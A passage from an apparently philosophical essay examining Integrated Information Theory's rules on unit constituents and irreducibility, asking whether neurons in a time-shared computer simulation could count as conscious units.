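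IIT bans units from sharing parts because of a worry about double counting, or, as *Only what exists can cause* puts it, about causal power being "multiplied for free". This worry is persuasive when one circuit works for several simulated neurons at the same moment, but less so when the circuit takes turns. In Ye's fly simulation, each arithmetic lane serves thousands of neurons one after another. One could assign the lane to each neuron only during that neuron's turn, and no causal power would be counted twice at any moment. IIT excludes this because it has a separate rule that a unit's constituents must stay fixed throughout an update. The worry about double counting doesn't support that rule, and ordinary neurons don't fit it easily either.

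Relaxing the rule would remove the simplest reason for denying that a simulated neuron could be a unit, but it would not by itself make simulated neurons units, let alone conscious. Someone would have to define φ_s for a unit whose parts change during an update, and a neuron's stored numbers would probably still score zero while the computer wasn't processing them.

The irreducibility rule has a stronger justification, because it excludes single minds made of two unconnected brains. Kanai and Ma's conditions don't obviously exclude them, because the joint states of two separate brains also follow their own causal rules. To count minds correctly, their theory would also need a test of unity, and they name integrated information as one candidate. That test need not include IIT's further requirement that a unit score higher than every smaller system inside it, which the chip with a store and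 a driver failed to meet.
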